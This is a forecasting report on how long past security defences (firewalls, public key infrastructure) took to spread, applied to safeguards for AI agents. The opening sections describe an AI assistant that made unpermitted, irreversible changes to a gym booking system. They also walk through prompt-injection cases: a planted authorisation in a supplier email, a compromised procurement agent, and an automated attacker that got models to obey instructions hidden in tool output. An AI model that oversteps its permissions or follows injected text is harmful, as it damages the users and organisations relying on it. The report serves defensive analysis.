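# How long past security defences took to spread, and what that suggests for AI agents

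## Fixing what counts as a threat, a defence and adoption

Firewalls, public key infrastructure, multi-factor authentication and zero trust each took years or decades to become common, although specialists had already publicly described the threats they addressed. Firewalls filter the traffic that enters a network. Public key infrastructure is the system of certificates that lets a browser check which site it has reached. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and zero trust checks every request, even one from inside the network. AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through tools such as email or a code runner, now face well-described threats too. The history of the earlier defences offers a way to estimate how long safeguards for agents will take to spread.

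The question is in what year most deployed AI agents will have protection against the attacks that people already know of today, in December 2026. The answer can move by years depending on what "most", "protection" and "already know of" mean, so a forecaster has to define those terms before estimating the year.

### The threat and the safeguards

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent can read an inbox, decide that a message needs a reply and send one without anyone watching each step.

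That ability makes possible prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a revised contract that a supplier has emailed. The email mentions that company rules already authorise the assistant to send acknowledgements. If the assistant sends one, it is acting on the supplier's text rather than the manager's request. An unwanted acknowledgement does no harm, but an attacker could use the same method to ask the assistant to forward the contract to somebody else.

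Such emails are hard to filter out. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes 4,200 email scenarios in pairs that differ by a single clause. In one version the sender claims an authority like the one above, and in the other the sender only says that an automated reply would be fine. Given only the email, two classifiers built to catch injections, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is not very surprising, since what matters is whether the company really gave that permission, and that cannot be determined from the email.

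In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as data, which the database will then never execute. A language model has no such marking. It predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it, including both the user's request and a stranger's email. David C advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. This report therefore counts permissions, identity, isolation and logging as safeguards, along with anything that tries to block the injection itself.

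An agent's permissions limit the damage an attacker can do, since at worst the attacker gains whatever direct access to the agent's tools would give. David C favours giving a model no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to privileged tools. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that does the opposite. To reduce friction, the company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then takes over one minor tool in the workflow and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

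In the same story, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted name, so the audit log looks normal and the company notices late. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted register. Isolation means keeping agents in separate compartments, so that a compromised customer-support agent cannot reach the one that handles refunds and no agent can rewrite the logs. Good logs can also give early warning. David C notes that an attacker usually needs several attempts, and failed tool calls may show up before the successful one.

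Some of these safeguards are useful even when there is no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Tighter permissions would have prevented the incident, but an injection filter would not have helped because nobody had injected anything.

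The safeguards are separate, so each needs its own adoption figure. Suppose that 80% of agents had adequate logging, 70% had their own identity, 60% had narrow permissions and 50% had isolation. The share with all four could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how the gaps overlap. A single forecast for "agent security" hides this, and will tend to be too optimistic.

The phrase "already know of" also needs limits, because attackers adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with fixed wording on simple agents had plateaued by mid-2025, and that human testers may now be nearing a plateau too. The Google DeepMind researchers then built an automated attacker that is itself an agent, and gave it random harmless actions as goals so that a model could not pass the test merely by recognising a malicious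 request. The attacker reliably got models to obey instructions planted in tool output, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

The sensible reading of "known attacks" is the known technique of planting instructions in material that an agent reads, with an attacker who rewrites them after each failure. Limiting the term to a list of known wordings would make the question too easy, and the answer might be a date that has already passed. If the term covered anything an attacker might ever devise, no defence in history would qualify.

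### The outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. Forecasters often disagree about how to choose a reference class, but the argument for using one is strong and goes back to two psychologists.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, which leads to what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take even after repeated overruns. This happens partly because the chances of separate delays add up. A builder may rightly think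 each of ten possible delays is unlikely, but if each has an independent one in ten chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the size of the effect. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel wrote down how long they expected to need, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had had two forecasts in mind at once, an inside view based on the details of the project and an outside view based on the record of other projects.

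Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then establishes the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project within it. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. They had reason to, since rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data had cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

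A forecaster taking the inside view of agents would look at this year's security products, draft standards and company budgets, and imagine how they will play out. One taking the outside view would instead check how long earlier defences took to spread once people knew they needed them.

An obvious objection is that AI is new and moves faster than anything in the record. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky go further and say that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record to consult.

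The leukaemia example helps because the wait for agent security has two parts, and only one of them resembles that question. The first is the wait for a defence that works, which depends on a discovery, and past discoveries are a weak guide to the next one. The second is the wait for people to use it, which depends on budgets, habits, old equipment and rules that organisations have faced many times before. The outside view is therefore much more trustworthy for the second wait than for the first.

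Kahneman and Tversky also suggest a way to compare cases that look too different. The absolute costs of development projects in unrelated technologies may not be comparable, but a forecaster can still compare their percentage cost overruns. The equivalent for security is to count the years between fixed points in each defence's history rather than compare calendar dates.

The outside view can include expert opinion. Kahneman and Tversky's correction starts from the class average and moves toward the expert's guess in proportion to the expert's accuracy. In their example, a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which gives an accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Someone with no scored record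 of predicting security adoption should use an accuracy score much lower than 0.6, which keeps the forecast close to the average of past cases.

The range around a forecast also needs care, because people tend to make it too narrow. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer, the truth falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Knowing about the particular case should also narrow the range less than most people expect. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.4, the range for one case should still be 92% as wide as the range for the whole class.

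Four histories are a small reference class by Flyvbjerg's standard. They also cover defences that people still talk about, whereas the curriculum expert's most useful fact was that 40% of teams gave up. A reference class made up of successes will suggest that every defence is eventually adopted, and a forecaster should adjust for that.

### Five milestones

To count years between fixed points, one has to define the points in the same way for every defence.

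| Milestone | What must have happened | What comes too early to count |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Practitioners have publicly described the threat as a general problem | A report of one odd incident |
| Workable defence | An ordinary organisation can obtain a defence that stops most of the recognised attack | A research prototype, or a product only a few giants can run |
| 50% adoption | Half of a stated population uses the defence | Half of the organisations that answered a vendor's poll |
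| 90% adoption | Nine in ten of the same population use it | Nine in ten of the largest members |
| On by default or required | The product ships with the defence switched on, or a rule or platform demands it | An option in a settings menu |

A lag is the number of years between two milestones, and it means little unless both are specified. "Firewalls took ten years" could mean that it took ten years for a product to appear or for customers to adopt it. A defence reaches maturity when at least 90% of a stated population uses it and it is on by default or required.

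The last milestone can arrive out of order. A vendor that switches a defence on for everybody may bring about the 50% and 90% milestones within months, while a regulator may require a defence only after nearly everyone has adopted it. The order shows whether a defence spread through defaults or one purchase at a time.

SQL injection shows why the middle milestones are needed. According to David C, the attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and another decade of breaches led to better defaults, so that it is now rare in websites. That total of roughly two decades or more doesn't separate the time spent finding a defence from the time spent getting programmers to use it. Forecasters need that split, because the case is evidence of slow adoption if the defence came early, but mostly of slow invention if it came late. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the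 pattern as companies build language models into most of their software, which is an outside-view forecast based on one past case.

Of the five, "workable defence" is the most open to dispute. The standard, "stops most of the recognised attack", is deliberately modest because requiring perfection would leave all the historical cases without a date. Firewalls, for example, never stopped every intrusion.

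### Which population, and how firmly

An adoption rate depends on which organisations are counted, and that choice can matter more than the choice of year. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 90% of large businesses had two-factor authentication, the most common form of multi-factor authentication, compared with 47% of all businesses and 43% of micro businesses. Large businesses were therefore at the 90% milestone, while businesses as a whole had not reached 50%. The survey covered only 155 large businesses, so their figure could be several points out in either direction. The gap was smaller for firewalls covering the whole network, which 93% of large businesses and 74% of all businesses had.

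Adoption figures vary even more for the web. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, relies on public key infrastructure to verify a site's identity. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) measured its use in several ways in February 2017.

| Population | HTTPS available | HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most popular sites worldwide | 87% | 23% |
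| About a million sites | 40% | 10% |
| About 101 million internet hosts | 10% | no figure |

Counting page loads gives different answers again. In the United States, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, against 36% in Japan. The median American Firefox user made 67% of page loads over HTTPS. American browsing had therefore passed the 50% milestone, while the million sites were still some way below it. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) attributes this gap to a minority of popular sites that supported HTTPS and received most visits.

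Even a single measure of adoption can vary with people's browsing habits. Felt and colleagues imagine two users who visit the same encrypted search page and open the same nine unencrypted results in the same order. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of that user's page loads count as encrypted. The other goes back to the search page between results, which raises the share to 50%.

A forecaster faces the same choice with AI agents, and could count the agents themselves, the organisations that run them, their users, or individual actions such as emails sent and payments made. If a few platforms host most agents, a change to one platform's defaults could sharply raise the share of agents protected while barely changing the share of organisations protected. Counting agents is also awkward because some create temporary sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The question as posed concerns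 agents, but also reporting the share of organisations protected would show whether protection had spread widely or only among the customers of a few vendors.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count everyone who has a defence or only those who enforce it by blocking the unsafe path. In February 2017, 40% of the million sites offered an encrypted connection over HTTPS, but most of them still served the unencrypted version to visitors who asked for it. Only 10% of the million redirected those visitors to the encrypted version. A redirect still leaves the first request exposed, so a site can also tell browsers to use only HTTPS in future, and 3% did. An attacker on the network can remove that instruction on the first visit, so browser makers keep a built-in list of sites that always require encryption, which covered 0.3% of the million.

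Surveys mostly use looser definitions of adoption. The British survey asks about any two-factor authentication for networks or applications, so a firm that requires it for a single application can truthfully answer yes. Surveys about agents could easily overstate protection in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored result. The owner of such a system would report having a permission control, but an attacker who later took over a component could still use the old approval because the system doesn't check new requests.

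### The curve between the milestones

Adoption data are patchy, and a forecaster will often know the share in two scattered years and want the date of a milestone in between or beyond. The usual tool is the logistic curve, an S-shaped line that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the adoption share at time t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches 50%, and k sets the speed. The curve follows from assuming that growth at any moment is proportional to both the share who have adopted and the share who have not: f′ = k · f · (1 − f). Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters for others to copy, and slows again near the end because few people are left to persuade.

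The time from 10% to 90% takes a few lines to derive. Rearranging the formula for a share p gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(k(t − t0)), and so t = t0 + (1/k) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

At 10%, p / (1 − p) is 1/9, so the date is t0 − ln 9 / k. At 90% it is 9, so the date is t0 + ln 9 / k. Subtracting one from the other leaves

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / k ≈ 4.4 / k.

*Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the general formula for the time between any two shares p1 and p2 as (1/k) · ln[(1 − p1) p2 / ((1 − p2) p1)]. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 90% takes as long as going from 10% to 50%, which is longer than people tend to expect when they see a defence pass the halfway mark.

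In an invented example, 10% of organisations used a defence in 2021 and 25% used it in 2024. The ratio of users to non-users tripled in those three years, from 1:9 to 1:3, so the growth rate k is ln 3 / 3, or about 0.37 a year. On a logistic curve, the ratio keeps tripling every three years, reaching 1:1 (50% adoption) in 2027, 3:1 (75%) in 2030 and 9:1 (90%) in 2033. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 / 0.37, or about 12 years.

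The 90% date is less precise than it looks. It would be 2031 if the true share in 2024 was 28%, and 2035 if it was 22%. An error of three points either way is ordinary for a survey, and it is enough to put the two dates nearly four years apart.

A worse problem is that the formula assumes every organisation will eventually adopt the defence, because the 1 on top of the fraction sets the ceiling at 100%. Suppose that 40% of organisations will never adopt the invented defence, because their equipment is too old or nobody requires them to. A curve with a ceiling of 60% passes through the same two points, 10% in 2021 and 25% in 2024. It reaches 50% in 2028, a year or so later than the first curve, but never reaches 90%. A forecaster could not tell from the two surveys which curve was right.

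*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general failing. Early data provide a good deal of information about k but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint, and forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the midpoint. This is partly because early figures come entirely from enthusiasts. If the reluctant majority behaves differently, those figures can't be used to predict when it will follow. Repeated predictions that world oil production was about to peak relied on similar curves, but output kept rising.

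Letting the software estimate the adoption ceiling is also unreliable. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, so a forecaster who relies on them will often predict that adoption will stop sooner than it does. Fixing the ceiling at 100% instead assumes that the defence will eventually be fully adopted.

*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) measures the speed of adoption between fixed levels, from market entry to 10%, from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%. This suits patchy records better than fitting a whole curve. The 50% and 90% milestones work in the same way. They don't require an estimate of the ceiling, and if a defence has stalled at 60%, the record shows only that it has not reached 90% so far. The logistic curve is then needed only to fill gaps between known points,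 and any date it gives beyond the last known point depends on the assumption that the holdouts will eventually adopt the defence.

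## Dating the adoption of firewalls

The firewall is a good first case because an organisation in the 1990s could put one on its own Internet connection without waiting for anyone else. The firewall's history therefore shows how long a defence took to spread when each organisation could act alone.

### One gate for the whole network

Ingham and Forrest's *Network Firewalls* defines a firewall as one or more machines on the boundary between two networks. All traffic between the networks has to pass through the firewall, and its rules let some through and block the rest. Data crosses the Internet in small units called packets. The simplest type of firewall, the packet filter, reads each packet's header, which gives the sender's address, the destination and a port number that shows which service the packet is for, such as mail or remote login. A typical set of rules lets staff open connections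 to the outside but lets outsiders reach only the mail server.

A proxy is stricter because it relays the traffic itself, so no outside machine connects directly to an inside one, and because it can act on the contents as well as the header. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, ran a file-transfer proxy that let in any amount of data but blocked all data going out.

Firewalls were attractive mainly because they saved work. DEC had more than 30,000 machines on its internal network and could not assume that all of them were secure. Ranum (1992) wrote in *A Network Firewall* that when somebody found a hole in the mail software, a company without a firewall had to patch every machine, while DEC could protect its whole network by patching the gateway. Ranum worked at DEC and so had reason to like the design, but the saving is hard to dispute. Packet filters also required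 nothing of users, as Ingham and Forrest point out, or of the organisations at the other end of the connection.

### From the Morris worm to a product

Break-ins were common before 1988. Bellovin, in *35 Years of Defending the Internet*, recalls the case of Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. A 75-cent accounting discrepancy in 1986 led Stoll to an intruder, whom he tracked for almost a year. Most of the people he contacted had hacker problems of their own. Stoll published an article about the case in May 1988.

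The Morris worm followed on 2 November 1988. This program copied itself between machines by exploiting flaws in the mail software and in a service that gave out information about users, by guessing passwords, and by using connections between machines that accepted each other's logins without a password. It destroyed nothing, but it multiplied so fast that it clogged the computers it reached. Avolio writes in *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* that the people who had built the Internet realised then that it was no longer a closed community of trusted colleagues. The recognition date is therefore 1988, because the worm could not be dismissed as one odd incident, as the events in Stoll's article could.

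A few companies already had firewalls in the 1980s. DEC's gateways had been running for over six years by June 1992, so they dated from 1986 at the latest, and Farrow writes in *Bill Cheswick on Firewalls* that Cheswick was working with a firewall at Bell Labs as early as 1987. Neither counts as a workable defence, because each was a private system at a company with its own network researchers. In 1989 Jeffrey Mogul published a paper on screend, the packet filter that DEC used, and Ingham and Forrest date packet filtering for security from that paper.

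Accounts differ on when the first commercial firewall, DEC SEAL, appeared. Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* gives 1992 as the year it shipped. Avolio, who managed the DEC sales support unit where Ranum worked, says it was delivered on 13 June 1991 to a large chemical company on the American East Coast.

The dates probably differ because DEC sold the firewall before it had packaged it as a product. According to Ranum and Avolio, in a joint history of their later work, an overeager DEC salesman sold a very large customer a copy of the firewall that Ranum had built for their own office. Ranum cloned it onto a couple of workstations, and only then had to write a manual and choose a name. Avolio adds that Ranum rewrote much of the code over the next few months. The first sale should therefore be dated to 1991, and 1992 is at best the year in which DEC had a packaged product to sell.

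An ordinary organisation would still have struggled to get a firewall in 1991, because setting one up took specialists who wrote the rules by hand in text files. In October 1993 Trusted Information Systems, a security company that had hired both Ranum and Avolio, released a free toolkit that more than 50,000 people downloaded. In 1994 Check Point brought out Firewall-1, which an administrator could set up with icons and a mouse. That December NIST, the American standards agency, published an introduction for newcomers, *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (1994). The best date for a workable defence is 1994, six years after the worm. Using the date of the first sale instead would add three years to every lag counted from that milestone.

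### How quickly large organisations installed them

Sales figures are the earliest evidence of firewall adoption. In Washington Technology's *Analyst's Corner*, John Pescatore of the market research firm IDC forecast that the firewall market would grow from $160 million in 1995 to nearly $1 billion in 2000, with prices falling by nearly half each year and unit shipments growing by 173% a year. At those rates, annual revenue would rise about sixfold over the five years while annual shipments rose about 150-fold, so revenue alone would badly understate how fast firewalls were spreading.

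The first figure for the share of Internet sites with a firewall dates from June 1996. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Internet Booms, So Do Hacker-Proofing Measures* reported a survey by the Computer Security Institute (CSI), a membership organisation for security staff, in which almost 40% of sites had no firewall. This means just over 60% had one. The newspaper gave no sample size. Many companies were not yet online, so the figure describes a fairly select group.

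From 1998 the data are closer to a series. The Computer Security Institute (CSI) ran an annual survey with the FBI's San Francisco office, and its *CSI/FBI 2000 Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2000) charts three years of firewall use. Three later sources extend the record: Schneier's *IT Must Be More Vigilant About Security, Survey Shows* (2001), IT World Canada's *Security breaches grow in number and cost*, and Gordon, Loeb and colleagues' *2005 CSI/FBI Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2005).

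| CSI/FBI survey of | Respondents with a firewall |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 81% |
| 1999 | 91% |
| 2000 | 78% |
| 2001 | 95% |
| 2002 | 89% |
| 2004 | at least 92% |
| 2005 | 97% |

Gordon and colleagues say only that firewall use in 2004 was within five percentage points of the 2005 figure, hence the "at least". CSI sent out the 2005 questionnaire in January, so the answers mostly describe 2004.

The fall from 91% to 78% cannot be real. It would mean that about one in seven organisations with a firewall removed it within a year, just as the Internet was becoming a more frequent point of attack, and that nearly all of them had put it back by 2001. The share with intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, rose from 42% to 50% in the same year. The original chart has both firewall figures, and Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* remarked on the drop at the time, so the fall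 is not a misprint in later accounts.

Chance doesn't explain the change either. About 500 organisations answered the question in 1999 and 629 in 2000, and with random samples of that size the figure would rarely move by more than four percentage points. The most likely explanation is that different people replied. The survey was anonymous and collected new answers each year, so nobody could follow an organisation from one year to the next. A forecaster should treat any single year's figure as uncertain by about ten points.

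Only 13% of recipients returned the questionnaire in 1998, 14% in 1999 and 15% in 2000. Rantala, of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, reported that 42% of companies replied to a 2001 pilot survey of cybercrime against businesses. The bureau concluded that even this rate was too low to produce valid national estimates.

The people who did reply to CSI were also unusual. In 2000, 30% worked for organisations with 10,000 or more employees, and 12% for organisations with fewer than 100. Gordon and colleagues say that all the 2005 respondents were CSI members or had attended its conferences, and were probably more "security savvy" than a broader sample. The series therefore describes large organisations with keen security staff, which probably adopted firewalls earlier than large organisations in general.

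In the British government's Information Security Breaches Survey of 2002, as summarised by the law firm CMS, 88% of large businesses with web sites had a firewall protecting the site. The figure in the American CSI/FBI survey that year was 89%. The surveys covered different populations, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the American figures for large organisations were not greatly overstated.

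### Smaller firms

In the same British survey, the share for businesses of all sizes was 66%, 22 points lower. Demunter (2005), in *Internet use in Europe*, reported a similar level for the European Union in 2004. Between 60% and 80% of enterprises with Internet access had firewalls, and the share was lower among small ones.

Norway has the best series. Statistics Norway's *Information and communication technology (ICT), use in enterprises* covers all enterprises with ten or more employees:

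| Year | Norwegian enterprises with a firewall |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 54% |
| 2004 | 66% |
| 2005 | 80% |
| 2006 | 86% |

These figures rise every year, as one would expect of real adoption. They also show that ordinary firms lagged well behind the CSI/FBI respondents. Norwegian enterprises reached 80% in 2005, seven years after those respondents had reached 81%. Differences between the two countries may explain some of that gap, but adoption also varied widely within Norway. Statistics Norway's *Use of information and communication technology in public administration* (2004) gives 95% for public bodies in a year when enterprises were at 66%.

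A logistic curve through the 2003 and 2006 figures has a growth rate k of 0.55 a year. On this curve, adoption reached 50% in late 2002 and 90% in late 2006 or 2007. The 50% date is fairly reliable because it falls only months before a measured point. The 90% date assumes that the remaining firms kept adopting at the same pace.

That assumption looks doubtful once the smallest firms are included. Statistics Canada's *Digital technology and Internet use, 2013* drew on about 17,000 enterprises of all sizes, including those with no employees. Greenhouse Canada reported from it that only 62% used a firewall. The British government's 2025/2026 figure was 74% for all businesses, most of which are micro businesses. By these figures, firewall use among businesses as a whole has still not reached 90%.

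The Canadian and British figures probably understate the true share. Statistics Canada warned that respondents may not know about protection built into software they already use. This can happen with any defence that is on by default, since an owner who never had to install it may believe the business has none.

### Homes and the Windows default

Home users came online later and with less protection. The first consumer Internet providers supplied no firewalls, according to Bellovin, and at first this mattered little because viruses mostly travelled on floppy disks. Ingham and Forrest note that Windows 95 and Windows 98 shipped with file sharing switched on, which many viruses exploited.

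The worms of 2003 showed what could happen to computers without firewalls. Slammer spread through database software in January, often on machines whose owners did not know they were running a database server. Blaster attacked ordinary Windows computers in August and knocked out the signalling network of CSX, an American railway. Blaster needed only an Internet connection and an open port, so even a simple firewall on the computer would have kept it out.

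Windows XP included a firewall from its release in 2001, but Microsoft left it switched off. In August 2004 the company released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on by default. Anyone who installed the update, or bought a new computer with it, had a firewall without having to choose one.

No good figure exists for the share of homes that had firewalls before the change. Demunter gives the percentage of Internet users who had installed or upgraded a firewall in the previous three months, which in 2004 was 26% in Britain and 25% in Germany but under 4% in Lithuania. These figures leave out people who had installed a firewall earlier and not upgraded it since, so they don't measure the share of homes protected.

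### The lags

| Milestone | Date | Years since recognition (1988) | Years since a workable defence (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial sale | 1991 | 3 | n/a |
| Workable defence | 1994 | 6 | 0 |
| 50% of large organisations | by 1996 | 8 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| 90% of large organisations | 1999 to 2004 | 11 to 16 | 5 to 10 |
| 50% of enterprises with 10 or more staff (Norway) | about 2002 | 14 | 8 |
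| Windows firewall on by default | 2004 | 16 | 10 |
| 90% of enterprises with 10 or more staff (Norway) | about 2007 | 19 | 13 |
| 90% of all businesses (Britain) | not by 2025 | more than 37 | more than 31 |

The 1996 date is the weakest because it rests on a newspaper's report about Internet sites rather than large organisations. The range for 90% of large organisations is wide because the CSI/FBI figures passed 90% in 1999, fell back below it twice, and stayed above it only from 2004. The 16-year figure for the Windows default probably overstates the delay for homes, since few had an Internet connection in 1988. Microsoft made the firewall a default one year after the Blaster worm.

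A usable firewall took six years to develop, and large organisations took a comparable time, five to ten years, to install one. For smaller firms, adoption clearly took longer than development.

### What firewalls did not stop

A firewall has to let some traffic through, and attackers began using that traffic. Bellovin and Cheswick had warned in their 1994 book that a firewall gives almost no protection against problems in higher-level services such as email. The ILOVEYOU worm got through firewalls as an email. Code Red and Nimda attacked web servers, which have to be reachable from outside. An email carrying a prompt injection for an AI agent would get past a firewall as ILOVEYOU did.

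Other attacks bypassed the firewall. Employees picked up Code Red on their laptops while travelling and brought it back to the office. Family members shared work laptops on unprotected home connections, and companies set up direct links with business partners that did not pass through the firewall. Each of these broke the assumption that everything inside the network could be trusted.

Schneier noted that in 2001, when 95% of CSI's respondents had a firewall, 64% had suffered some form of unauthorised access. CSI defined unauthorised use broadly enough to include employees sharing offensive jokes through the company's mail server, so the 64% does not measure break-ins alone. But 40% said that outsiders had penetrated their systems.

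In Bellovin's summary, the attack surface, meaning the range of openings available to an attacker, grew as firewalls spread. He rates it as moderately low in 1990–1995, when firewalls were still new, and very high in 1996–2003, when most large organisations had one. Cheswick told Dark Reading that he had not personally used a firewall since the 1990s, the decade when most of CSI's respondents installed theirs.

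## Dating the adoption of public key infrastructure

A firewall protects the machines inside a network, but it can't protect a message once it leaves. Anyone who controls a cable or a Wi-Fi point along the way can read the message, change it, or answer in place of the intended recipient. Public key infrastructure (PKI) guards against this. It only works if both ends of the connection take part, so no organisation could adopt it alone, and it took much longer to spread than the firewall.

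### One connection, step by step

Before a browser in a café sends a customer's password to a bank's website, it must check that the machine answering belongs to the bank and that nobody else in the café can read the traffic.

The bank's server has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to anyone who asks. The server can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The weak point is how the browser gets the public key, because an attacker running the café's Wi-Fi could send it a different key and pose as the bank.

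A certificate solves this problem. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues certificates for free, describes one as a small file that contains a site's domain name, its public key and the signature of a certificate authority. A certificate authority is an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls a domain. The authority may, for example, ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site, which only the site's operator could do.

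The connection then goes like this:

1. The browser contacts the server, which sends its certificate.
2. The browser checks that the certificate names the right domain, has not expired and has a genuine signature. To check the signature it uses a list of certificate authorities' public keys, which, as Increment explains, comes with the browser or the operating system.
3. The server signs part of the exchange with its private key. An impostor with a copy of the certificate could not do this.
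4. The two machines agree on a temporary secret key and encrypt everything that follows with it.

An eavesdropper can't see the password but, as Felt and colleagues note, can still see the name of the site and roughly how much data passes. The certificate doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, because a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of the bank's name can get a valid certificate for it.

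The customer doesn't have to do anything, but the site's operator has to get a certificate, configure the server and renew the certificate before it expires. According to *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, the operator must also stop the pages from loading images or scripts over unencrypted connections, or the browser may block them.

Certificates can also identify people. A company can issue one to each employee for logging in, and an email program can use them to sign or encrypt messages, usually through the S/MIME standard. These uses have spread far less than encrypted web connections, so they need separate dates.

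### An invention that came before its threat

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public key cryptography in 1976. Two years later Loren Kohnfelder, an undergraduate at MIT, proposed certificates in a thesis. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, dates from 1991 and originally had no security.

Netscape, which made the leading early browser, introduced HTTPS in about 1994 and released the first public version of its encryption protocol, SSL, in February 1995. Aas, Barnes and colleagues write in *Let's Encrypt* that the main purpose of HTTPS was to protect payments and login details. Netscape would hardly have built it unless practitioners already saw eavesdropping as a general problem, so 1994 is a reasonable recognition date, and 1995 is the earliest date for a workable defence. This gap of about one year is shorter than the six years between the Morris worm and a usable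 firewall because the hard mathematics behind HTTPS had been ready since the 1970s.

### Twenty years to reach half of page loads

For a long time, few sites other than shops and banks used HTTPS. This was still broadly true around 2009, according to *50% of the websites now redirect their traffic to https encrypted pages* (Gelbmann, 2019).

Good figures start in the mid-2010s, when browser makers began to publish the share of page loads that used HTTPS. For Firefox, *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) gives the first and last points of a ten-year series. *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (BetaNews, 2017) gives the figures for October 2015 and February 2017. The figures for the end of 2017 come from EFF (2017), a digital rights group, and *Looking Forward to 2018* (Aas, 2017). The 2019 figure comes from ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs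 Let's Encrypt. For Chrome, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for 2015 and 2020, and Aas and Barnes's paper gives the one for 2019.

| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Chrome page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | under 30% | no figure |
| 2015 | 37.8% (October) | 30% to 45% |
| February 2017 | 52.9% (peak) | over 50% on desktop computers |
| End of 2017 | 66% to 67% | higher than Firefox |
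| 2019 | over 80% | 72% to 95% |
| About 2020 | about 80% | 95% to 99% |
| End of 2024 | just over 80% | little change since 2020 |

Chrome's figures are ranges because they differ between operating systems. In November 2016, Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* reported that more than half of Chrome's desktop page loads used HTTPS. Threatpost reported that Firefox first passed 50% for a single day in October 2016, and on a two-week average in early 2017.

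Small movements in these series mean little. Let's Encrypt's *LE 2016 in Review* (2017) put HTTPS use in Firefox at about 49% at the end of 2016, while Aas gave 46% for the start of 2017. The holidays may explain the gap, since Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use falls at weekends and around Christmas, perhaps because work sites are more likely than leisure sites to encrypt.

The Chrome and Firefox series differ more seriously on the 90% milestone. Chrome's passed it in about 2020, but Firefox's never did. ISRG's *10 Years* (2025) describes the Firefox series as having stayed around 80% since reaching that level. A forecaster with only the Firefox series would conclude that a fifth of the web had never adopted encryption.

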